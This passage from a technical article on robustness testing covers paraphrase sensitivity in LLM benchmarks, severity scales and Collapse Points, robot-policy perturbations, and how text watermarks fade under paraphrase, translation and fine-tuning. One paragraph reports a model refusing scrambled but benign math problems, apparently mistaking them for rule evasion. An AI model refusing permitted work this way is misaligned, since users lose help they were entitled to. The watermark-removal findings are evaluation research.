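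Since all the theorems are true, a model could also do badly because unusual wording makes it more likely to answer "false". Thomas and Thomas checked this by writing and paraphrasing a subtly false version of each theorem, for example one with a condition missing. Rewording led Haiku to accept 15% of the false statements it had originally rejected and to reject 40% of the true statements it had originally accepted. Haiku becomes less consistent in both directions, but much of its high rate comes from rejecting true statements in unfamiliar wording.

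### How the choice of families can decide the ranking

In Thomas and Thomas's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each did worse than the other on a different family of paraphrases. One family reverses the order of a comparison, so that "the square root of *x* is at least 0" becomes "0 is at most the square root of *x*". Sonnet failed 16.7% of these items and GPT-4o failed none. Another family replaces a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two divisors". GPT-4o failed 10% of these items and Sonnet failed 6%.

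The better model in a test that combines these two families depends on how many items each family contributes. If a share $w$ of the items reverses comparisons and the rest unpack definitions, the failure rates in per cent are

$$\text{Sonnet: } 16.7w + 6(1-w), \qquad \text{GPT-4o: } 10(1-w).$$

Sonnet has the lower failure rate if $w$ is below about 19%, and GPT-4o does if it is above. A test with 10% comparisons therefore ranks Sonnet higher on paraphrase, a test with equal shares ranks GPT-4o higher, and both results are accurate. No model in the study was best on all eight families, so the choice of shares affects every overall ranking.

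The example uses few items. Sonnet's 16.7% is 4 failures out of 24, and the rate was half as high in the extended set. The gap on definitions is two answers out of 50. The square-root theorem is also questionable as a test item. It holds for every real number only because Lean, the proof software behind Mathlib, sets the square root of a negative number to zero. In school mathematics a negative number has no real square root, so "false" is a defensible answer to either wording.

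Romanou and colleagues found larger differences between families. Adding quotation marks, line breaks or similar characters around the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 22 points, while paraphrasing the question did not measurably lower it. Extra spaces around punctuation left the ranking of six open models largely intact, with a rank correlation of around 0.9, but quotation marks and line breaks lowered the correlation to about 0.65.

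Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because it counts even a swap between two neighbouring models, which with six models still leaves a correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. They ran each test only once, so some of the swaps may be noise. Small swaps and noise are less likely to explain the lower correlations for quotation marks and line breaks.

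Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the kind of change made little difference, and they regard the various changes as different ways of adding noise. Their average over many models and tasks may have hidden effects specific to one model. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), sensitivity depends jointly on the model, the dataset and the kind of change. It also depends on the type of question, since a model may take a small change in an opinion question as a hint about how to respond. A result for one family of changes therefore can't be generalized to all changes in wording.

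### Controls for a paraphrase test

A tester first needs to know how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. In a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, two of the judges, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated the coherence of the same 250 summaries. When the instruction was repeated word for word, Llama gave the same rating every time, but DeepSeek did so only 67% of the time. When the instruction was reworded, Llama gave the same rating 67% of the time and DeepSeek 62%. Llama's ratings therefore changed because of the wording, while nearly all of DeepSeek's apparent sensitivity to wording was noise.

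Subtracting the noise works only if the noise is small. If a model often gives different answers to the same wording, rewording can't lower its agreement much further and will seem harmless. In a pilot run, a wrong setting lowered a judge's self-agreement to 86%, which was enough to hide the entire effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues now draw no conclusions about a judge on a task where its self-agreement is below 90%.

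People should check the scoring by reading a sample of the replies that the program marked wrong after a paraphrase. If most of them contain the right answer in an unexpected form, the tester has to fix the scoring before drawing any conclusion about the model. The sample should also include replies marked right, because lenient scoring can count wrong answers as right.

People should also review the paraphrases before any model answers them. If testers look only at items that many models failed, they will miss faulty paraphrases that happen to produce the expected answer, and they may throw out fair but hard questions. Reviewers can still use the cross-model check to choose which items to look at first, as long as they judge for themselves whether each item is faulty.

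The instructions need the same review as the questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after finding that one instruction meant the opposite of the others. A perfectly consistent judge had to change its answer for that instruction, so every judge looked less consistent than it was. That version also always put the better of two candidates first, so a judge that answered "A" every time got a perfect score for consistency. The new version shows each pair in both orders.

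Testers who report a strict score should also give the number of wordings and the score that random errors would produce at the same accuracy. For unlearning, where a single leak refutes the claim that a model has forgotten a fact, the baseline is a model that never knew the fact, asked the same number of times. Testers should also choose the families and their weights before seeing any results.

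A finding that holds for 25 models may rest on much less evidence than 25 independent models would provide. Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges came from eight developers, and seven of the judges came from the same one. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each developer as one group, the effect of rewording clearly exceeded their threshold of two percentage points on only two of the four tasks. It would have done so on all four if they had counted every judge as independent.

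## Whether a suite can locate where a property fails

The controls above help a tester decide whether a failure under rewording is real, but they don't show how much rewording it takes to cause one. A report that a model "fails with irrelevant context" could mean that one stray sentence is enough or that it takes a whole page. To find out, testers apply each transformation family at several severities and plot the score at each one. The boundary is where this plot, called the *degradation curve*, first falls below the tester's threshold.

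### A scale with five levels

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) describes a suite of this kind, built from 100 school mathematics problems. Six of its seven families leave the answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors, formatting changes, irrelevant sentences, padding with text on the same topic, and extra instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to point that out. Each family has five levels.

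A language model wrote the variants, and language models may return a light paraphrase when asked for a heavy one. Counting light paraphrases as heavy would make the tested models look more robust than they are. Golsefid therefore assigned levels by measuring how far each variant had moved from the original, so a variant requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 went into level 2.

For five of the families, the measurement compares the two texts character by character. If $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of both texts, the severity is

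$$1 - \frac{2M}{T}.$$

The distance between two texts is 0 if they are identical and 1 if nothing matches. Each family of transformations uses its own bands to convert this distance into a level. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the added text is, from a mild "perhaps" at level 1 to a supposed command from an administrator at level 5.

Of 5,673 candidate variants, 4,473 (79%) passed the validity gate. The gate checked that each variant kept the numbers in the original problem, and for most families a language model also judged whether the meaning had changed. Golsefid leaves human checking to future work, so some faulty variants may remain.

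Golsefid ran the suite on OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft's phi4-mini, a small open model. All four are now old, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current models.

### Reading off the boundary

Golsefid calls the boundary the *Collapse Point*. It is the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the original problems:

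$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.8 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\},$$

where $L_0$ stands for the original problems and $L_k$ for level $k$. For example, gpt-4o-mini solved 89.3% of the originals, so its threshold is 0.8 × 89.3%, or 71.4%.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on originals** | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| **Threshold** | 78.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 57.8% |
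| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

Irrelevant sentences pushed gpt-4o-mini below its threshold at level 1, but paraphrases never did. A developer using this model could learn from this to keep stray text out of prompts and worry less about wording. o4-mini stayed above its threshold at every level of the first five families. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only five points higher than gpt-4o-mini on the original problems, but it handled irrelevant sentences and padding at every level.

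The 80% threshold is a convention, and a different one would change the table. With a 95% threshold, gpt-4o-mini's cutoff would be a score of 84.8%. Its average score on formatting changes across all levels, weighted toward larger changes, was 81.2%, so formatting would probably have a boundary too.

Each threshold depends on the model's own accuracy, so a weaker model has a lower threshold. This makes sense for paraphrases, which test how much of its ability a model keeps. It makes less sense for unanswerable questions, where the threshold depends on skill at arithmetic but the test measures whether the model declines to answer. A score of 65% on those questions would count as a collapse for o4-mini but not for phi4-mini. Another weakness is that gpt-4o-mini graded the replies to these questions, including its own.

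### What a level measures

The character measure means different things in different families. Adding 200 characters of padding to a 200-character problem, with the problem itself untouched, gives a severity of 1 − 400/600, or 0.33. A paraphrase as long as the original gets the same severity if a third of its characters no longer match. Nothing suggests that these two changes are equally hard for a model, and the separate bands for each family don't fix this.

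Image tests have run into the same difficulty. *AegisBench* (2026) tests software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs. Its strongest smoke haze and strongest dust haze leave the pictures with almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector found 39% of the people under one haze and 6% under the other. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adjusted its own image distortions to match the levels of an existing suite on two measures of image similarity, but its level 5 distortions were often harsher than the existing suite's.

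Readers can therefore use the table of Collapse Points to compare models within a row, but not transformations within a column. The table shows that padding affects gpt-4o-mini at a lower level than it affects o4-mini. It doesn't show that irrelevant sentences are worse for gpt-4o-mini than padding, even though the model's boundary is at level 1 for irrelevant sentences and level 3 for padding.

For unanswerable questions, the levels aren't amounts of anything. They are five kinds of question, as Golsefid acknowledges.

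| Level | Why the question has no answer | Share recognised, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2 | It cites invented evidence | 78–90% |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | It involves something invented | 33–67% |
| 5 | Its premise is impossible | 7–8%, but 47% for phi4-mini |

If Golsefid had listed impossible premises first, every model would have collapsed at level 1, so a Collapse Point is not informative for this family, although the shares in the table are.

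This family also distorts the overall curve. Across all families, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 65% at level 5, and the other models fell to between 41% and 46%. Golsefid attributes the sharp drop at level 5 mainly to the impossible premises. But unanswerable questions make up only 8.7% of the whole suite. If they had the same share at level 5, and o4-mini recognised 7% of them and got 98% of everything else right, its accuracy there would be about 90%. Even if it had also failed every test with conflicting instructions, its accuracy would still be 77%.

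Level 5 therefore probably has a different mix of families from the suite as a whole, with fewer of the tests that o4-mini passes easily. This could happen if the language model seldom wrote paraphrases or formatting changes extreme enough to count as level 5. A curve that pools all the families can then fall because the mix of tests changes, even if no family gets harder.

### Curves that jump, stay flat or rise

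A boundary is easiest to interpret if the score falls steadily as severity increases. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with robots. It ran seven robot-control models in simulation on 40 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It applied 22 changes at three strengths each, with 200 attempts at every setting. The table shows success rates for five of the resulting curves.

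| Model | Change | None | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Motion blur | 92.5% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 2.0% |
| TBD-VLA | Motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| π0.5 | Camera shake | 97.0% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 23.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Distracting instructions | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Extra objects on the scene | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

One extra clause in the instructions stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely, so its boundary lies somewhere below the mildest setting. π0.5 did better as the number of extra objects rose from one to three to five, and the increase of 17.5 points over 200 attempts is too large to be chance. The 80% rule would still put π0.5's Collapse Point at the mild setting, because 75.5% is below its threshold of 77.6%, and the Collapse Point wouldn't show that π0.5 almost recovered at the strong setting.

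π0.5 would get a Collapse Point at the mild setting for all 22 changes. Fourteen of them left its success rate between 70% and 76%, including light image compression, a few typing errors in the instructions and small errors in the reported positions of its joints. It would be odd if such different changes did nearly the same damage, so part of the loss may come from something that all the altered runs had in common. A tester needs to check this by running the same software with the severity set to zero before using the unaltered runs as a baseline.

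The levels can also differ in kind, which the scale doesn't show. When Chen and colleagues withheld the robot's readings of its own position, the mild setting replaced each missing reading with the previous one, while the two stronger settings used zeros. TBD-VLA's success rate fell from 68% to 39.5% between the mild and medium settings, and part of this drop may come from the switch to zeros rather than from the larger number of missing readings.

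*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested whether higher severity levels do more damage, using nine models that answer questions about pictures. Many curves did not follow that order. One kind of blur, which mimics looking through frosted glass, did the most damage at its lowest setting and the least at its highest. The paper concludes that how bad a picture looks to a person is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a model.

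### How many tests each level needs

Each point on a curve comes from a limited number of tests, so chance can move the boundary. For a true accuracy $\theta$ and $N$ independent tests, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}}.$$

At gpt-4o-mini's threshold of 71.4%, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 20 tests per level and 4.5 points with 100. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, or roughly 20 points with 20 tests.

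Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 85% at level 1 to 60% at level 5 and drops below this threshold at level 4. The table shows how often a tester would place the boundary at each level.

| Level | True accuracy | Boundary placed here, 20 tests per level | Boundary placed here, 100 tests per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 7% | under 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 29% | 20% |
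| **4** | **68%** | **30%** | **60%** |
| 5 | 60% | 14% | 18% |
| No boundary found | | 2% | under 1% |

With 20 tests per level, the tester would find the right level 30% of the time and place the boundary too early 54% of the time. Early errors are more common because the rule stops at the first score below the threshold, so each level before the true boundary is another chance to stop too soon. With 100 tests per level, the tester would be right 60% of the time and usually one level off when wrong.

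The rule can also indicate a boundary that doesn't exist. If a model's true accuracy were 80% at all five levels, at least one score would fall below 71.4% in 66% of experiments with 20 tests per level, and in about 10% of experiments with 100.

If Golsefid's tests were spread evenly over the levels, each level would have about 78 unanswerable questions and 164 formatting changes. But the tests all come from the same 100 problems, and variants of one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than as many independent tests would. Golsefid gives no confidence intervals. Some boundaries could easily be off by a level, though chance is unlikely to explain why conflicting instructions affected gpt-4o-mini at level 2 and o4-mini only at level 5.

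The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable for small samples, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a model passes all 20 tests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%. The standard correction for related questions also failed in their simulations when there was little data.

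A tester can allow for this uncertainty by reporting the boundary as a range, from the last level where the whole confidence interval is above the threshold to the first level where the whole interval is below it. With 20 tests per level, the range will often cover most of the scale, in which case the experiment was too small to locate the boundary.

### Many families at one intensity

Testers with a fixed budget can also test more families instead of more levels. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations, each at a single intensity, to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others mix the text of two problems, spell every word backwards, or write the problem back and forth across a grid. For all but the "not not" version, the prompt explains the change and asks the model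 to undo it before solving the problem. Ordinary code makes every change and can reverse it exactly, so the suite avoids the mistakes language models make when paraphrasing.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model. It also fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A developer would fix refusals and wrong answers in different ways, so a tester should record how a model failed as well as when.

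Small differences within a family had large effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, but only 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B, an open model, dropped from 16% to about 1%. Testing only the rows would have made Gemini look much better at reading grids.

Because the suite applies each transformation at only one intensity, these scores don't show where the failures begin. Qwen3-30B solved none of the problems when the letters of two problems alternated, but it might have solved some if only one sentence had been mixed this way. The suite comes closest to a severity scale when it mixes two problems line by line, word by word and letter by letter.

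Testers could combine the two approaches by running many families at one strong setting, then adding levels only for the families that caused failures. This saves work if milder changes do less damage than strong ones. It would miss a case like the frosted-glass blur, so at least one mild setting per family is worth including in the first round.

### Predicting failures from the model

Testing every problem under every change takes a lot of computation, so some researchers are trying to predict the failures instead. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition for such predictions. Entrants receive a mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. They may use the model's internal activity as evidence. Štefánik and colleagues consider determining robustness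 against every possible change intractable, so the competition covers a fixed set. Their two baseline methods reached accuracies of up to 58% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* describes an entry from November 2026. In the competition data it used, each pair of a model and a problem has a single label based on the largest drop in accuracy over seven families:

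$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi),$$

where $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on the original problem and $a_\phi$ its accuracy under family $\phi$. The model counts as robust on that problem if $\Delta$ is at most 0.10 and as fragile if it is at least 0.25. The organisers leave out the cases in between.

Taking the largest drop makes the label sensitive to noise. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time under every family, and the tester samples eight answers for each. Two wrong answers in one family are enough for a drop of 0.25. This will happen in at least one of the seven families 34% of the time, and the problem will count as fragile even though the model rarely fails.

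The entrants guessed that models are more robust on easy problems. They measured difficulty by how long one model reasoned about each of 497 problems, none of which had robustness labels. They then trained a simple formula to estimate that length from a model's internal activity as it reads a problem. On 34 labelled cases, the method was right 28 times, compared with 24 for using the length of the problem's text and 18 for guessing the same answer for all of a model's problems. This comparison may favor their method, because they had used the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. On 14 hidden cases, their method was right 10 times and constant guesses were right 9 times.

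The pattern reversed on MATH, where the easier problems were more often the fragile ones. The entrants measured how well their estimate separated robust from fragile cases, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. It scored 0.88 on the competition problems but 0.35 on MATH.

The likely reason is that different families produced the labels in the two sets. In the competition sample, the family that adds a contradictory premise decided the label most often, though this is based on only seven problems. On MATH, a family of rewrites called "domain" lowered the tested model's accuracy by at least 0.25 in 86% of cases. "Fragile" therefore meant something different in each set, and a method trained on one would mostly learn to predict a weakness that rarely matters in the other. Separate predictions for each family would avoid this problem but would need far more labelled cases than the few dozen available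 here.

### Claims that a boundary supports

Golsefid's results support a claim such as "on these problems, gpt-4o-mini stayed above 71.4% under paraphrases up to level 5, but not with irrelevant sentences at level 1." They don't cover other subjects or languages, or a paraphrase combined with an irrelevant sentence. In the table of Collapse Points, "none" means that no failure appeared in the range tested, so a more extreme change in the same family might still cause one.

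Results at two tested levels also don't guarantee what happens between them. When Chen and colleagues put the robot's camera slightly out of focus, π0.5 succeeded 72.5% of the time with a blur of 0.5 pixels and 27% with 1.7 pixels. If the tester requires 50%, the boundary probably lies between the two. Testing at 1.1 pixels would halve the gap, and two more rounds would narrow it to 0.15 pixels. But this search assumes that success falls steadily as the blur increases, and success did not fall steadily as extra objects were added. Where a formula predicts the boundary, as it does for some watermarks, measurements that agree with the formula give some reason to trust it at untested severities.

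A boundary is most useful when its scale has units that a user can measure. π0.5's success rate was 72.5% when its commands arrived one step late, 63.5% at three steps and 35% at five. An engineer who knows the delay in a real system can compare it with these figures, although the results come from simulation. A boundary at "level 3" of a character measure is much harder to use, because few people know how far their own prompts are from a benchmark's wording. *AegisBench* uses levels that run from mild to severe but aren't matched to conditions in real incidents. Its curves can show how strong haze must be to defeat a detector, but a rescue team would need separate data on how often it meets haze that strong.

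## Whether surviving one transformation predicts surviving another: text watermarks

A tester who knows how much paraphrasing a method survives still has to decide whether to test translation and fine-tuning. If methods that survive one kind of change usually survive the others, testing one family is enough. Text watermarks are a good test case because researchers have tested the same watermarks against many kinds of change. For the simplest watermarks, a formula also predicts how fast the signal fades.

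### The detection score

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each choice, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely. The green-list watermark described earlier adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the green tokens. The green list depends on the secret key and the last few tokens, so it changes at each position and readers don't notice a constant preference for certain words.

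The detector uses the key to rebuild the list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If a text has $N$ tokens, of which $K$ are green, and a share $\gamma$ of tokens would be green by chance, the detection score is

$$z = \frac{K - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The score $z$ is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the count in unwatermarked text. If 25% of tokens would be green by chance, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 100 green tokens, then $z$ is (100 − 50)/6.1, or about 8.2.

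The detector flags a text if $z$ is above a threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of watermarked texts it flags. In theory, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of 4 gives about 3 in 100,000. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so testers compare true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

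Real text doesn't quite follow the theory. For example, if a phrase occurs twice, the detector counts the same evidence twice. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, avoided this by counting each distinct sequence only once. They also tried 50 keys for each kind of watermark, kept the one whose results on unwatermarked text best matched the theory, and checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

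### How fast the signal fades

Suppose someone replaces a share $\delta$ of the tokens at random, and each new token is green only as often as chance predicts. If the green list depends on just the previous token, a token keeps its signal only if both it and the token before it survive. The probability of that is $(1-\delta)^2$, so the average score becomes

$$z(\delta) = z_0\,(1-\delta)^2,$$

where $z_0$ is the score before editing. The 200-token text starts at 8.2 and reaches a threshold of 4 at about 30% edits. With 800 tokens and the same share of green ones, the score starts at 16.3, because the excess grows with the length of the text but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The boundary then moves to about 50% edits. The average score equals the threshold there, so the detector still catches roughly half of the texts.

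The watermark's design matters as much as the text's length. If the list depends on the previous three tokens, four tokens in a row have to survive, and the 200-token text reaches the threshold at 16% edits. If one fixed list applies everywhere, it reaches the threshold at about 51%.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that edits fall independently across the text, replacements are unrelated to the green lists, and the length stays the same. Real rewriting breaks these assumptions. A person may rewrite one paragraph and leave the rest alone. If the edited 30% of tokens formed a single block, about 70% of neighbouring pairs would survive instead of 49%, and the score would fall only to 5.7. Translation, by contrast, replaces nearly every token.

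### A decay law checked on translated text

In *ChainMark*, Li-Chen and Kim (2026) derived this law for their own watermark. Their key assigns every token to one of five groups arranged in a circle. At about half of the positions, those where the model is least certain, it has to pick a token from the group after the previous token's group. The detector counts how often consecutive tokens follow this order, which happens 20% of the time by chance. Each step involves two tokens, so random replacement again multiplies the score by $(1-\delta)^2$.

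From this they calculate that the watermark survives edits to 29.3% of tokens, regardless of the text's length or the number of groups. This result depends on a threshold halfway between the average for unwatermarked text and the expected average for watermarked text, so that detection fails when half the signal is gone, and $(1-\delta)^2$ equals one half at 29.3%. But their experiments used a fixed threshold of 2.33. Their formula gives a 200-token text a score of 14.1, so the boundary under the same law is 59%. The average score they measured was higher, at 25.4, which would move the boundary to 70%.

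To check the law, they translated 300 watermarked texts into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back into English, which gave 1,200 texts. The round trip changed about 69% of the tokens for the three European languages and 81% for Chinese. The scores fell no more than the law predicts, and often much less. The detector caught 82% to 84% of the texts translated through the European languages and 73% of those translated through Chinese. Under the law, changing 81% of the tokens would reduce a score of 25.4 to about 0.9, so the detector should have missed most of the texts translated through Chinese.

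The law derived from random replacement gave a lower limit on the score after back-translation but a poor prediction of it. Li-Chen and Kim call the law conservative. They also take the experiment as support for the 29.3% figure, but it hardly tests that boundary because the average edit rates were more than twice as high.

ChainMark survived translation much better than KGW, a standard green-list watermark. Li-Chen and Kim used unwatermarked text to set each method's detection threshold at a false-positive rate of about 1%. At those thresholds, ChainMark's detection rate fell from 100% on unaltered watermarked text to 68% after translation into Chinese and back, while KGW's fell from 67% to 13%. ChainMark's text was also less natural, with about twice the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They didn't test paraphrase, so the results don't establish whether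 ChainMark would keep its lead there.

### Different leaders for paraphrase and translation

Other researchers have tested both families on the same watermarks. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, designed a watermark called DEW to survive changes of wording and language. It adjusts each token's score according to the meaning of that token and of the three before it. Tokens with similar meanings get similar adjustments, so a synonym or a translation should keep part of the signal.

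The experiment compared DEW with ten other schemes on 200-token texts generated by Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased or translated the watermarked texts, without translating them back. The table shows true-positive rates for six of the schemes, with thresholds that allow 1% false positives on untouched English text. Each figure is an average over three runs of 500 texts.

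| Watermark | Untouched | Paraphrased | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEW | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| SynthID | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| KGW | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |

Scores on untouched text were little help in choosing a watermark. Eight of the 11 schemes had detection rates of at least 99.7% on untouched text, but their rates after paraphrasing ranged from 10% to 65%.

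A scheme's rank after paraphrase didn't reliably predict its rank after translation either. ATW came first after paraphrase but lost nearly all its detections in German, while DEW was fifth after paraphrase and first in both German and French. Across all 11 schemes, Kendall's tau is 0.24 between the paraphrase and German rankings and 0.89 between German and French, so the ranking in one language predicted the ranking in the other well. These numbers are rough, since several schemes had almost no detections after translation and ATW accounts for much of the disagreement between paraphrase and German. Without ATW, tau between those two rankings rises to 0.42.

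ATW bases its signal on the meaning of the preceding text, but not of the token it is choosing. That can help with a paraphrase, which keeps many of the original words, but a translation replaces them. Schäfer and colleagues tested this by removing parts of DEW. At a weaker setting than the one in the table, the full version was detected in 35% of cases after paraphrase and 44% after translation into German. A version that used only the meaning of the context reached 57% after paraphrase but just 4% in German. Part of its gain on paraphrase may come from a stronger initial signal, but the loss in German clearly comes from ignoring the tokens' own meanings.

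The result for German also depended on the model that wrote the text. At the same weaker setting, DEW's detection rate after paraphrase was 37% on Gemma-7B and 50% on Falcon-7B, no worse than on Llama, but in German it was 4% and 6%. Replacing those models' representations of token meaning with Llama's raised the German rates to 51% and 48%.

Even when paraphrasing is the only transformation, which watermark does better can depend on how strong the paraphrasing is. Schäfer and colleagues tested this in a single run of 500 texts with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with adjustable strength. At the mildest setting tested, ATW scored 93% and SIR 87%. At the strongest, ATW scored 58% and SIR 67%.

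### Thresholds set on English text

Another weakness of the translation results is that Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds on untouched English text. They warn that the false-positive rate may be different after paraphrase or translation. If translation into German raises the score of every text, watermarked or not, the detector will flag more unwatermarked texts as well as more watermarked ones.

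DEW's higher detection rate in German probably comes from the threshold, since another of their results suggests that the watermark was about equally hard to detect in German and French. They compared translated watermarked texts with translated unwatermarked ones and calculated how often a random watermarked text would score higher than a random unwatermarked one, where 50% is chance. For DEW the figure was about 76% in both languages, compared with 95% after paraphrase.

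At a looser threshold, which allowed 5% false positives in English, DEW detected 90.4% of watermarked German texts. If only 5% of unwatermarked German texts had been above that threshold, a watermarked text would have scored higher than an unwatermarked one at least 86% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.904 \approx 0.86$). The measured figure was 76%, which is possible only if the false-positive rate in German was at least 16%.

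Translation may have had the opposite effect on ATW. Its detection rate in French was 0.3%, below the 1% expected for unwatermarked English text. ATW might do better with a threshold set on French text. The ranking in the table therefore applies to detectors that use their English thresholds for every language. A fairer test would also translate unwatermarked texts and set a separate threshold for each language.

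### Changes to the model's weights

Gloaguen and colleagues put several watermarks into the weights of Llama-2-7B, where users can't simply switch them off, then changed the model and tried to detect the watermark in its output. To embed KGW-D and KTH-D, they trained the model to imitate text with an ordinary watermark. GaussMark adds a small amount of random noise, derived from a key, to some of the weights. The Unremovable watermark gives each token a fixed random bonus or penalty through an extra component that popular open models lack.

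The table shows true-positive rates at a 5% false-positive rate, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which use 1%. The fine-tuning rows are for training that updates all the weights.

| Change to the model | KGW-D | KTH-D | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98% | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 100% | 79% | 97% | not tested |
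| Equal merge with the unwatermarked model | 50% | 15% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization and pruning did almost no damage to the watermarks, because both aim to keep the model's behaviour close to the original, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. A developer who tested only these two would have concluded that three of the four watermarks were durable, but none survived fine-tuning on web text. The quantization results don't carry over to other properties either, since quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge.

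Unremovable is the clearest case of a watermark that survives one major change and not another. It was easily the best after merging but fell to 24% after 500 training steps on web text, where GaussMark did better. It survives merging because, with the formula used here, an equal merge leaves its random bonuses and penalties at about 71% of their original size, which is still enough for detection. Each figure in the table comes from only 100 texts, so gaps of about ten points may be chance, but the difference between 93% and 24% is not.

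A watermark's survival under one kind of fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict its survival under another. After 2,500 steps on mathematics, KGW-D remained at 99% when fine-tuning trained only a small set of additional weights, compared with 55% when it updated all the weights. The training data can also change which watermark survives better. In a separate experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues put a watermark into two versions of GPT-2, a small older model. One version learned the watermark from the start of its training, and the other learned it only after ordinary training. After 2,500 steps on mathematics, the first version led 91% to 81% at 1% false positives. After 2,500 steps on web text, it trailed 57% to 63%.

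### Training a watermark to survive merging

If durability were a single quality, making a watermark survive one change should also help it survive others. Scharff and colleagues' work tests this. They trained watermarks to survive merging by repeatedly blending the model with its unwatermarked original during training and rewarding a strong watermark in the blend. The method worked well on merges. For the KTH watermark in Llama-3.1-8B, merging the watermarked model equally with the original lowered detection from about 90% to 2% at a 1% false positive rate, but with this training, detection after the merge was 87%.

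The training used only merges made by plain weighted averaging, but it also helped with more complicated merging formulas. It did little against fine-tuning. The table shows detection of a KGW watermark on English text after fine-tuning without any merging.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary watermark | Trained to survive merging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| German | 35.4% | 33.8% |
| Mathematics | 34.9% | 36.1% |
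| French | 52.0% | 51.4% |

Differences this small could be due to chance, since each rate comes from 500 prompts. The special training helped slightly more on text in the language or subject of the fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still removed most of the watermark. For instance, after fine-tuning on German, detection on German text was 17% with the special training and 14% without it.

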